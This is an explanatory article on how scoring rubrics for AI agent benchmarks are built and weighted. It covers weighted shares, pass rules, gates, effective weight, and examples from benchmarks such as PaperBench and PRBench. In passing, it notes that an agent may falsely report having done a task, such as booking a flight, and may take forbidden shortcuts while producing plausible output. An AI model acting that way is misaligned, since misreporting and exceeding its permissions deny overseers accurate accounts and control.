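# Rubric design and weighting in evaluations of AI agent behaviour

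## What a scoring rubric for an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code terminal or a folder of files. A scoring rubric for an agent is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, and a rule for combining the points into a score. Researchers and companies use rubrics to grade work that has no single right answer, such as a research report, a legal draft or a reply to an unhappy customer. They usually do this within a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, and publish a single number for each agent, called its headline score. The rubric author, who writes the criteria and sets the points, can be a domain expert, a team of paid annotators or another AI model.

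*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where they turn a teacher's unspoken sense of quality into written standards that a second teacher can apply. A marker using holistic scoring gives the whole essay one grade, while one using analytic scoring grades parts such as thesis, organization and evidence separately, then adds up the results, and can weight the parts by importance (Syracuse University, *Analytic Rubrics*). Agent evaluators mostly adopted the analytic form and divided it further into yes-or-no statements, which Chen and colleagues call atomic. A strict educator would call the result a weighted checklist rather than a rubric, because a classroom rubric also describes weak, middling and strong work under each heading. Concerns about rubric quality date back to at least 1997, when ASCD's *What's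 Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics*, written for teachers, called rubrics "all the rage" and warned that flaws made many of them "almost worthless".

Some agent tasks need no rubric. When an agent repairs a program, evaluators can run the program's tests and see whether they pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, contrasts such coding tasks with research tasks, where experts may disagree about whether a report covers its subject. Everyday errands are often of the second sort. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks for personal assistants, used automatic tests for ten tasks and rubrics for the other 90, because most people ask an assistant for a note, a reply or an edited file, and a program that compares strings of text grades those badly. (Several of the authors work for Parsewave, a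 firm that builds tasks of this kind for AI laboratories.)

### The run and its record

One ShellBench task shows what goes into a rubric. A user, Zainab, wants a dinner spot for that evening. She asks for a short note with one recommendation, the near-misses, and the exact files that settled budget and timing. The agent gets 180 files to search. A saved web page lists a bistro as open, but an email from the bistro says a private party has taken it over. Two branches of a Thai restaurant are easy to confuse. One of the four diners cannot eat shellfish, and another cannot eat sesame. A run is a single attempt at this task, including the record of the agent's actions and its final output.

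The record matters because an agent's account of its work can be wrong. Anthropic separates the transcript, which holds everything the agent wrote and did, from the final state of the environment. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps three separate records of each run: the agent's actions, the logs of the services it called, and a snapshot of the files and data it left behind.

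A criterion can test only what the judge can see. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errands on a simulated personal computer, gives its judge the agent's complete action history for every criterion. The ShellBench judge inspects the finished note or the state of an application, so its verdicts on the dinner task can show which files the agent named but not which ones it opened.

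### Criteria and verdicts

The dinner rubric has nine criteria. Four concern correctness: the note must recommend the one suitable restaurant, rule out those that almost qualify, name the files behind the decision, and treat both allergies as hard limits. The other five list things the note must not do, such as repeat a friend's private family news or suggest a time that would keep Zainab from being back online by 8:45.

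The judge, usually a language model but sometimes a person, marks each criterion as met or not met. Evaluators check a model judge by having people grade the same items. They often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Koc and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 278 verdicts and found 89.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.75. Annotators confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes and 64 of its 80 fails, so the judge wrongly failed criteria more often than it wrongly passed them. Human experts also disagree with one another. In *LifeSearch*, a benchmark of research reports by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), two or three experts independently labelled each of 402 criteria, and the average kappa between experts was 0.715. Some disagreement with a model judge therefore probably comes from the wording of the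 criteria.

An outcome criterion concerns the end result of a run, such as whether the customer received the right refund, while a process criterion concerns how the agent got there, such as whether it confirmed the customer's identity before paying. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) uses both when sorting runs for training, because a successful run can include needless detours or unintended changes, and a run that the environment blocked near the end can still contain good work.

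Evaluators disagree about how much process to score. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Ye and colleagues warn that an agent can take a forbidden shortcut and still produce a plausible result. In their comparison, a plain model judge missed 44% of the safety violations detected by their own pipeline, which adds code checks on the recorded actions. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic's own sample task for a refund agent requires an identity check. That step is worth scoring because the database shows the same payment whether or not the agent confirmed who was asking. There is little reason to score details that don't matter in themselves, such as the order in which an agent opens two files.

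### Weights and the weighted share

A weight is the number of points a criterion adds to the score or takes from it. The commonest way to combine weights is the weighted share, points earned divided by points available:

score = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and y is 1 if the run meets it and 0 if it does not. Wang and colleagues use this formula with weights between 0 and 1, which annotators set in steps of 0.1 according to how much each criterion matters to the user's request. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so doubling all of them does not change the score. Raising a single weight reduces the influence of all the other criteria.

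Small rules for unusual cases also affect the score. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, excludes a criterion that does not apply to a run from both the numerator and the denominator, but a criterion that the judge cannot assess stays in the denominator and earns no points. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional projects, allows negative weights for faults, divides by the positive points alone, and raises any total below zero to zero.

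A criterion's effective weight is its influence on the differences between agents' scores, which can differ from its stated weight. A criterion that every agent meets has no effect on those differences, however many points it carries.

### Pass rules

A pass rule turns the verdicts on one run into a result for the task. The evaluator can report the weighted share of criteria met, which gives credit for partly finished work. Anthropic argues for partial credit using the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund. That agent is better than one that fails immediately, so it should score higher.

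A threshold turns the score into a pass or a fail. Liu and colleagues pass a finished project at 75 points out of 100 and an intermediate piece of work at 90. The best system in their study, Claude Opus 5, averaged 79.8 on intermediate work, but only half of its submissions reached 90.

All-or-nothing scoring passes a run only if it meets every criterion, so weights have no effect. Koc and colleagues use this rule because work that breaks one constraint may be useless to the person who asked for it. In the dinner task, 828 of 846 runs picked the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only the criterion for naming the source files. Under a weighted share with equal weights, each of those 518 runs would have scored 8/9, or 89%. Zainab did ask for the files, so the criterion is fair. But under the all-or-nothing rule, omitting one fails a run just as sending a guest with a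 shellfish allergy to the wrong restaurant does, and whether the two should count equally is a separate question.

The rule also means that a run fails if the judge wrongly marks even one criterion "not met". Koc and colleagues compared single verdicts with human ones, but not the results for whole tasks.

Evaluators can apply more than one scoring rule to the same runs. Jang and colleagues report that the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, earned 81.8% with partial credit and met every criterion on 55.4% of tasks. GPT-5.4 mini scored about six points higher than the larger of two Qwen models with partial credit (48.8% against 42.5%), but fully solved two and a half times as many tasks (19.0% against 7.6%).

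A gate is a criterion whose failure sets the whole task score to zero, whatever else the agent achieved. Ye and colleagues multiply the rest of the score by a safety term, which falls to zero if the agent takes any action that the task forbids. Gates can also stop an agent from earning points by doing nothing. *Anchor* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent must sort incoming orders or repair a broken plan. An agent that changed nothing would still have passed some of the checks, so *Anchor* includes gates that set that agent's score to zero.

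Evaluations commonly mix scoring rules. In OfficeTown, for instance, a run counts as a pass if it meets every criterion labelled "required", regardless of the others, while a separate weighted score includes all the criteria.

### From task results to one number

The evaluator still has to combine the scores from different tasks. Wang and colleagues compute the share within each task and then take a plain average, so a task with forty criteria counts as much as one with ten. Liu and colleagues also average their 11 projects equally, but they calculate the pass rate on intermediate work by pooling all 150 pieces. Each project contains between 6 and 21 pieces, so the longest project affects the pass rate three and a half times as much as the shortest.

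Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each task and must decide how to count the repeats. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each run has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Across ShellBench, 42.9% of single runs passed. When runs were grouped in threes, at least one run passed in 59.9% of the groups, and all three passed in 26.5%. The counting method can change which model ranks first. In the main results of Ye and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, while Claude Opus 4.6 most often passed all three attempts. Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how closely two such rankings agree, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

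### A worked example: the refund

Suppose a customer asks a support agent for a refund, and the rubric has five criteria worth 15 points in total: the agent refunds the correct amount (5 points), checks the customer's identity (5), logs the case (2), explains the decision (2) and closes politely (1). If Agent A fails only to check the customer's identity and Agent B fails only to refund the correct amount, each earns 10 of 15 points, or 67%.

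| Weights and pass rule | Agent A (no identity check) | Agent B (wrong amount) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, weighted share | 67% | 67% |
| Correct amount raised to 10 points | 75% | 50% |
| Identity check raised to 10 points instead | 50% | 75% |
| Equal weights | 80% | 80% |
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Original weights, gate on the identity check | 0% | 67% |

Both agents' behaviour is the same in every row. With a threshold of 75%, both fail under the original weights and pass under equal weights. If the correct amount carries 10 points, agent A scores exactly 75%. It would pass under a rule like that of Liu and colleagues (at least 75) but fail under one like that of Ye and colleagues (more than 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1).

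Penalties can also hide differences between agents. If a criterion deducts 5 points for revealing another customer's address, an agent that handles the refund perfectly but leaks an address scores 10/15. A and B get the same score on the original weights, though the three agents have quite different problems.

No calculation can show which row is right. A fraud department would want the extra points, or the gate, on the identity check, while a customer waiting for money might put them on the amount. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)*, which documents a tool for scoring agents against weighted criteria, says users have "full control over what 'good' means". Someone has to exercise that control before any agent can be scored. A reader of a headline score therefore needs to find out who chose the criteria and weights, how much a different choice would have changed the scores and the ranking,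 and whose idea of success the score reflects.

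## What weights do to a total score

In the refund example, which agent came out ahead depended on which criterion got the five extra points. Simple arithmetic shows when this can happen, and why the points printed beside a criterion can be a poor guide to its influence on a ranking.

### When two agents change places

If a run simply meets or fails each criterion, the criteria that both agents meet add the same points to both scores, and those that both fail add nothing. Only the remaining criteria can separate the agents:

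A's score − B's score = (points for criteria only A meets − points for criteria only B meets) / total points

Agent A outranks agent B exactly when the criteria that only A meets weigh more in total than those that only B meets. Suppose a rubric for a market briefing has 20 criteria, of which both agents meet 14 and both fail two. Only A meets one criterion, worth 5 points, and only B meets the other three, worth 2 points each. B wins by 6 points to 5, but raising A's criterion to 7 points reverses the order. Changing the weights of the 16 shared criteria alters the size of the gap but not which agent is ahead.

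If agent A meets every criterion that agent B meets and at least one more, A scores higher under any set of positive weights. The choice of weights can change which agent ranks higher only when each meets a criterion that the other misses.

Some criteria have graded scores between 0 and 1. A judge may award part marks, or an evaluator may average verdicts over many runs, so that an agent which names its sources in 90 runs out of 100 gets 0.9 for doing so. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for clarity, while agent B scores 0.7 and 0.9. Let w be the share of the weight on accuracy, with the rest on clarity. A gains 0.2w from its lead in accuracy and loses 0.3(1 − w) from its deficit in clarity. The two are equal when w is 0.6. Above 60% A ranks first, and below it B does. In general, if A leads by a on one criterion and B leads by b on the weighted average of all the others, the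 agents swap places at

w* = b / (a + b)

The further the actual weight is from w*, the more secure the order is. If the rubric author gave accuracy 20% of the weight, B would stay ahead after any modest revision. If accuracy had 58%, raising it to 62% would reverse the order, and few authors could explain why they chose one figure over the other.

### A weight is an exchange rate

Economists and statisticians faced the same problem with composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one number for ranking countries or universities. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings* that the ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is a rate of substitution, which sets how much one item must rise to offset a fall in another. If accuracy has a weight of 60% and clarity 40%, a gain of 0.15 in clarity offsets a loss of 0.10 in accuracy. In a rubric with met-or-not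 criteria, failing one 4-point criterion lowers the total as much as failing two 2-point criteria.

People who set weights usually think about how important each item is, but a weighted sum uses the weights as exchange rates between changes in the items. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a common procedure in which experts distribute 100 points among the items and give more to those they consider important. Those points can differ widely from the right exchange rates, because the experts are judging a whole subject rather than a particular change. According to *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting*, a study of how planners choose sites, weights in a sum must be proportional to the value of a unit change in each item. In a met-or-not rubric, the unit change is the step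 from failing a criterion to meeting it. A rubric's author may rightly think safety is the most important part of medical advice, but if the criterion asks only for a closing line that recommends seeing a doctor, the weight should reflect what that line is worth to the patient.

For a rubric author, "How many formatting faults would you accept to avoid one wrong figure?" is therefore a better question than "How important is accuracy?" The answer depends on someone's preferences, whatever data is available. The OECD handbook reviews statistical methods, expert panels, opinion polls and comparisons of items in pairs, and concludes that weights are "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them. This includes equal weights, which treat a point on one criterion as worth a point on any other.

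### Compensation

When a rubric adds up points, enough small successes can outweigh one large failure. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion worth 5 points and six minor ones worth 1 point each. An agent that fails only the essential criterion scores 6/11, or 55%, while an agent that meets only the essential criterion scores 5/11, or 45%. The wrong agent ranks first, even though the essential criterion has five times the weight of any other.

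To prevent this, the essential criterion must carry more points than all the minor ones together. If many criteria are ranked in strict priority, each weight must exceed the sum of all the weights below it, so the weights grow very fast. The smallest whole numbers that work are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With ten criteria, the top one carries 512 of the 1,023 points, and the bottom three together carry only 7.

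The OECD handbook compares two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Their sums are equal, though conditions in the two countries would be very different. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the uneven country 2.14 and the even one 6. A geometric mean is therefore useful when criteria have graded scores. When each criterion scores 1 if met and 0 if not, a single unmet criterion makes the product zero, so the geometric mean becomes all-or-nothing scoring.

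Another remedy in the handbook is to compare countries in pairs and add up the weights of the indicators on which each is ahead. If agents A and B are each judged on a single run with met-or-not verdicts, this method compares the total weight of the criteria only A meets with the total weight of those only B meets, which gives the same ranking as the weighted share. A rubric author who wants to prevent met criteria from compensating for unmet ones therefore needs a gate or a required criterion, not a different way of adding the weights.

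Adding points also assumes that the value of meeting one criterion does not depend on the others, which is called preferential independence. The handbook calls this a very strong condition and gives an example from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together damage plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Agents' work often violates the condition too. A clear explanation of a refund is useful when the amount is right but may be harmful when the amount is wrong, because it makes the mistake more convincing. A weighted sum awards the same 2 points either way. The rubric's author can fix this by writing the criterion so that the explanation earns points only if it explains the correct amount.

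### Double counting

Rubric authors split broad requirements into smaller criteria that a judge can check, and this changes how much each requirement counts. Suppose an agent must book a particular hotel for particular dates. The rubric has three criteria about the hotel (the right name, the right address and the right nightly rate) worth 2 points each, and one about the dates worth 3 points. An agent that books the wrong hotel will probably fail all three hotel criteria and lose 6 points, while an agent that books the wrong dates loses only 3, even though each hotel criterion is worth less than the dates criterion. The OECD handbook gives the general rule that if two items measure the same thing and carry weights w₁ and w₂, that thing has a weight of w₁ + w₂.

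Even when all criteria have equal weight, a quality with more criteria counts for more of the total score. If a report rubric has eight criteria on formatting and two on accuracy, each worth 1 point, formatting makes up 80% of the total. Features that are easy to break into checkable statements, such as headings, word limits and file names, are the most likely to be overweighted. The soundness of an argument is harder to divide, so it may get only one criterion.

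A rubric author can correct a true duplicate by merging the criteria or by splitting one weight between them. Identifying duplicates is harder, because two criteria that always pass or fail together in the tested runs may still describe separate duties. The handbook discusses an index of business technology in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88. It leaves open whether these are one thing or two, and advises developers to consider what the items mean as well as how they correlate. In the hotel example, the criteria are duplicates by meaning, because sending a traveller to the wrong building is one mistake rather than three.

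### Criteria that every agent meets

Suppose agent A earns 6 of 10 points on a task and agent B earns 4. The rubric's author then adds a criterion worth 10 points, "the output is in English", and both agents meet it. The scores rise from 60% and 40% to 80% and 70%. The order is the same, but the gap has halved. If the pass mark is 75%, A now passes. A criterion that no agent meets lowers all the scores and also narrows the gap.

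When a benchmark averages scores across several tasks, adding a criterion that every agent meets can change the ranking. Suppose A scores 60% and B 40% on one task, and A scores 60% and B 75% on a second. A has the higher average, 60% against 57.5%. If the first task then gains a criterion that both agents meet and that carries half the task's weight, their scores on it rise to 80% and 70%, and B has the higher average, 72.5% against 70%. The new criterion doesn't distinguish between the agents, but it halves A's lead on the first task, which gives the second task more influence on the ranking.

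Such a criterion may still belong in the rubric, because it records something the agents can do and will show if a later agent can't do it.

### Effective weight

A criterion's effective weight therefore depends on how the agents perform as well as on its points. Paruolo and colleagues take a formula for it from work on psychological tests in the late 1960s. For criterion i with stated weight wᵢ and verdict yᵢ (1 or 0), and with T as an agent's total,

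effective weight of i = Cov(wᵢyᵢ, T) / Var(T)

The variance, Var(T), measures how spread out the agents' totals are. The covariance, Cov, is positive when agents that earn the criterion's points tend to have high totals and negative when they tend to have low ones. The effective weights of all the criteria add up to 100%.

The table applies this to four imaginary agents, P, Q, R and S, that each write a briefing.

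| Criterion | Points | P | Q | R | S | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right conclusion | 4 | met | met | met | met | 40% | 0% |
| Names the source of each figure | 2 | met | met | – | – | 20% | 54.5% |
| Dates each source | 2 | met | met | – | – | 20% | 54.5% |
| Fits on one page | 2 | – | met | met | met | 20% | −9.1% |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **10** | **6** | **6** | | |

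The totals have a variance of 2.75. The points for naming sources (2, 2, 0 and 0) have a covariance of 1.5 with the totals, so this criterion's effective weight is 1.5 divided by 2.75, or 54.5%. Reaching the right conclusion has the largest stated weight but doesn't affect the ranking, because every agent does it. Scores on the two sourcing criteria rise and fall together, and together they account for more than 100% of the variance. The page limit has a negative effective weight because agents that leave out their sources can meet it more easily. Meeting the limit still adds 2 points to an agent's score, but those points narrow the differences that sourcing creates.

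These figures depend on both the rubric and the agents being scored. If a fifth agent fits its briefing on one page but fails everything else, the effective weight of the conclusion rises from 0% to 50%, even though the rubric is unchanged. A criterion that the judge marks erratically can also gain effective weight, because the noise makes its scores vary between agents.

Paruolo and colleagues prefer a different measure, because a negative number cannot be a share of the variance. They calculate how much the variance of the totals would fall, on average, if one criterion were held fixed. For a criterion that is either met or not, this equals its squared correlation with the total. In the table, it is 82% for each sourcing criterion and 3% for the page limit. These figures can add up to more than 100%, because fixing one of two strongly correlated criteria largely fixes the other.

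Their survey of real indices found large gaps between stated weight and influence. The 2009 version of the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by income, education and life expectancy, gave its four indicators weights ranging from 11% to 33%. All four had roughly equal influence because countries that do well on one tend to do well on the rest, and the survey calls such weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights, but holding one constant would have removed about two thirds of the index's variance and holding the other constant less than a tenth. This happened because countries that do well on some of the index's components tend to do badly on others.

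Changing the weights often cannot close the gap between an item's stated importance and its influence on the total score. Paruolo and colleagues tried this on five indices and found that four would need a negative weight on at least one item, which would lower a country's score for doing well on that item.

They regard a mismatch as a fault in an index, but that judgement is too strong for agent rubrics. Giving four points for the right conclusion may accurately reflect how much a wrong one would harm the reader, even when every agent succeeds. But a company using the ranking to choose between P and R should know that the result depends mainly on how they handle sources.

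### Averaging tasks and pooling criteria

A benchmark's rubrics usually differ in length, which creates another set of weights that its designers may not have chosen. Suppose one task has 4 criteria and another has 16, all worth 1 point. Agent A meets all 4 on the short task and 8 on the long one, while agent B meets 2 and 12. Averaging the two task scores gives A 75% and B 62.5%. If the evaluator instead pools all 20 criteria, B leads with 14 met (70%) to A's 12 (60%).

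In the pooled score, each criterion is worth 5%, so the long task carries 80% of the weight. In the average of the task scores, each criterion is worth 12.5% on the short task and about 3% on the long one. The OECD handbook similarly warns that when an index groups its indicators by theme, weighting the indicators equally gives more total weight to themes with more indicators.

Pooling criteria across tasks is reasonable if a longer rubric reflects a larger piece of work, as it may when each criterion stands for one deliverable. It is harder to defend when length depends on the rubric writer's habits, because a writer who splits requirements finely gives that task more influence on the total. Averaging by task avoids this, but it counts a two-minute errand as much as a week-long project. An evaluator who wants to avoid both problems can set task weights explicitly, for example based on the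 time a professional would need.

### The argument that weights hardly matter

Many psychologists have long held that the choice of weights makes little difference. This view grew out of attempts to predict outcomes, such as a student's grades, from several measurements. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that with enough positively correlated measurements, almost any weighted sum gives the same predictions. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated what a forecaster loses by ignoring the best weights. He took k uncorrelated measurements on a common scale, assumed that their best weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced each weight with 0.5. The loss from each replacement is the square of the difference between 0.5 and the best weight. Wainer put the expected total loss at k/96 of the variance in the outcome. His integral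 omits the probability density, which is 2 on an interval of length one half, so the correct figure is k/48. With three measurements, the forecaster loses about 6% of the variance rather than 3%, which is still modest.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared equal weights with human judgement and with weights fitted to data. In one study, people used ten measures to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average. An equally weighted sum of the ten measures correlated at 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 for fitted weights tested on new cases. In a study of psychiatric diagnoses, however, equal weights did worse than fitted weights, at 0.34 against 0.46. Dawes concluded that expertise lies mainly in knowing which variables to look at. For rubric authors, this would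 mean spending their effort on choosing criteria and very little on assigning points.

The argument depends on how strongly the criteria correlate with each other. Dawes notes that if X and Y are uncorrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. If X and Y have correlation r, the two totals correlate at (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). The table gives the correlation between totals for twenty criteria, ten with single weight and ten with double, before and after the two groups swap weights.

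| Correlation between criteria | Correlation of the two totals, 2 criteria | Correlation of the two totals, 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | not possible |
| −0.8 | 0.00 | not possible |

Weights matter less when a rubric has many criteria that correlate positively. The row for uncorrelated criteria shows that having many is not enough. (Two cells have no figure because twenty criteria cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another.) If stronger agents tend to do better on nearly everything, a long rubric will produce much the same ranking under most weights. Only re-scoring real runs can establish how often that holds.

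All the criteria must also point in the same direction, so that meeting each one is a good sign. Wainer advises discarding any measurement whose direction is unclear. "Asks the user a clarifying question" is one example, because the question is helpful if the request is ambiguous but a nuisance otherwise. Giving such a criterion a small weight does not solve the problem, because it is still unclear whether to add or subtract the points.

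Dawes adds that the measurements must be on a standard scale, so that each has the same spread, before they are summed. Rubric scoring omits this step. A criterion that half the runs meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that 98% of runs meet has a standard deviation of 0.14. Equal points on these two criteria are therefore unequal weights in Wainer and Dawes's sense. Standardizing would multiply the weight of the rarely failed criterion by about three and a half relative to the other, and the multiplier would change with every new set of agents.

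### Where the argument fails

Wainer and Dawes were mostly trying to predict outcomes they could later observe. A rubric often defines success instead of predicting it, which leaves the evaluator with no outcome to test the weights against. Two sets of weights can produce highly correlated scores, and so order most agents similarly, without either set being right.

Two rankings can be highly correlated and still differ near the top, where places matter most to readers and to developers who advertise their benchmark results. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on technological achievement under several weighting methods. Equal weighting gives each of eight indicators 12.5%, while a method based on experts' comparisons gives university enrolment 25% and telephones 5%. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.95, and Finland comes first in both. But under the experts' weights, South Korea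 rises from fifth to second and the Netherlands falls from sixth to eleventh.

The argument is weakest when a rubric has few criteria and they trade off against each other. Suppose an agent earns credit for speed, by finishing within ten steps, and for caution, by asking before any action it cannot undo. Each question to the user takes a step, so agents that do well on one criterion tend to do badly on the other. A fast agent scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for caution, and a careful one scores 0.4 and 0.8. With equal weights they tie at 0.6, so the ranking depends on whether the rubric's author gives more weight to speed or caution. Doubling the weight on speed puts the fast agent ahead by 0.70 to 0.53, and doubling the weight on caution puts the careful one ahead by 0.67 to 0.50.

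Dawes describes a dispute of this sort from 1974, when the Denver police wanted a new bullet more likely to stop an attacker and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, got policymakers to name the qualities that mattered: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones, and the city council accepted a bullet that was more effective and less likely to injure than the one in use.

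Dawes presents the case as a success for equal weights, and they did settle the argument. However, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so three equal weights put about two thirds of the total on avoiding harm and one third on stopping power. Dawes also notes that all but eight of the bullets had an alternative that was at least as good on both effectiveness and harm, and better on one. Any positive weights would have led to one of those eight, but the choice among them still depended on how much extra risk of injury the city would accept for a more effective bullet.

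## How published benchmarks chose their criteria and weights

Someone had to settle a trade-off like Denver's for every published rubric. Benchmark developers usually say who wrote the criteria and what the weights represent, but they less often explain how a particular weight was chosen or what happened when experts disagreed about it.

### PaperBench and its trees of criteria

OpenAI put an unusual amount of labour into the rubrics for *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early set of rubrics for agents. The benchmark asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Given a paper's text, an agent must write code that reproduces the paper's results, without looking at the original code. The evaluators then run the code on a fresh machine, and a model judge grades it against a rubric that the agent never sees.

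Each rubric is a tree. The single requirement at the top is to replicate the paper's core contributions. This divides into broad parts of the work, then into narrower parts, until an expert can check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge marks only these lowest-level criteria, called leaves, as met or not met. The rubrics for the 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total. Every item is weighted relative to the others under the same heading, and a heading's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. A leaf's share of the paper's score is therefore the product of the shares along its path from the top.

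One of the papers is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A leaf in its rubric checks that a component called the encoder sorts each reward into one of 32 bins. In the table below, the first and last weights (3 and 1) come from the real rubric, and the other numbers are invented.

| Item on the path | Weight | Total weight under the same heading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
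| The paper's methods | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |
| The model's architecture | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| The encoder-decoder network | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| The encoder | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Rewards sorted into 32 bins | 1 | 5 | 20% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.0094, so the leaf is worth 0.94% of the paper's score. The headline score is a plain average over 20 papers, so the leaf accounts for about 0.05% of it. A few weighting decisions near the top of a tree can affect the score more than hundreds at the bottom. For example, raising the weight on methods from 3 to 6 would increase that branch's share from 3/8 to 6/11, and every leaf under it would count for 45% more with its own weight unchanged.

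In a flat list, splitting a requirement into more criteria gives it more weight. The tree also prevents this, because a branch keeps its share and any new leaves divide it. If the author split the five encoder criteria into ten equal ones, each would be worth half as much and the encoder's total weight would stay the same. Similarly, averaging by paper gives every paper equal weight, however many leaves its rubric has. The shortest rubric has 69 leaves and the longest 1,963, so an average leaf in the shortest counts 28 times as much toward the headline score.

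Starace and colleagues use three types of leaf: code leaves for whether the program looks correct, execution leaves for whether it ran, and result leaves for whether its output matches the paper's findings. They accept that result leaves alone could define a replication, and say they added the others to give credit for partial progress. An agent can therefore earn points on a paper without reproducing its findings. The 20 rubrics together contain 3,674 code leaves, 4,076 execution leaves and only 566 result leaves, about 7% of the total. Result leaves may carry more than 7% of the score, because their share depends on weights higher in the tree.

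Scores depend heavily on which leaf types are graded. OpenAI also published a cheaper variant that grades only the code leaves. With the same agent software, OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on that variant and 24.4% on the full benchmark. The correlation between o1's results on the two versions was only 0.48.

PaperBench weights each rubric item by its importance to the paper being replicated, which may differ from how hard it is to implement. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and colleagues reviewed it. One of the paper's original authors then checked it under a "formal agreement", often over several rounds. This took weeks per paper. OpenAI approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. An original author knows which experiments mattered most to the argument, but also has a stake in how important each contribution looks. Starace and colleagues describe the rounds of feedback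 but don't give the terms of the agreement or a rule for settling disagreements over weights between the engineers and the author.

The best agent in the main tests, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. These scores date from early 2025 and are only a historical baseline, because several generations of models have appeared since.

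### Points from −10 to 10

For answers as short as a two-page legal opinion, a tree with hundreds of leaves is excessive, so developers often ask experts for a flat list of criteria, each with a point value. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, used criteria written by physicians and worth between −10 and 10 points each. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) adopted this scoring method for 1,100 questions in finance and law. It mainly tests chat models that answer without tools, but the point scale isn't specific to chat.

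Akyürek and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells expert-labelled data to AI developers. The firm recruited 182 professionals to write both the questions and the rubrics. Contributors in law needed a law degree, and those in finance needed a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience. The contributors wrote 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 per question. Some criteria deduct points for irrelevant material, such as discussion of a section of the US tax code that has no bearing on the case.

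To set a weight, an expert first picks one of six levels and then a number within that level's range.

| Points | Level | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | Critically important | Without this, the response fails to address the question |
| 4 to 7 | Important | Improves the response, but an acceptable one could lack it |
| 1 to 3 | Slightly important | Nice to have |
| −1 to −3 | Slightly detrimental | A minor flaw or an irrelevant tangent |
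| −4 to −7 | Detrimental | A significant error in a response that is still generally valid |
| −8 to −10 | Critically detrimental | Makes the response invalid, harmful or unethical |

These descriptions make the numbers much easier to interpret, but they do not match the arithmetic. They define the top and bottom levels as pass-or-fail conditions, while the formula only adds or deducts a large number of points. Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion worth 10 points and ten important ones worth 4 points each. A response that misses only the critical criterion earns 40 of 50 points, or 80%, although by definition it has failed to address the question. A response that meets every criterion but contains an error worth −10 also gets 80%, although it is by definition invalid.

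Experts can also agree on how important a criterion is and still give it different weights. One may give a "slightly important" criterion 1 point and another may give it 3, which triples its influence relative to the other criteria.

### Criteria drawn from finished work

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from finished documents, because professionals asked to list what matters in their work may leave out things they do by habit. The team collected 1,723 documents written by practitioners in 57 financial occupations, with at least 20 per occupation from three or more institutions. A language model listed the marks of professional quality in each document, and the team kept those that appeared in at least 60% of the documents it analysed for an occupation. For example, brokers' research reports always include a section on risks, even though a client's request would not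 mention it. The team works at Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company develops the Qwen models.

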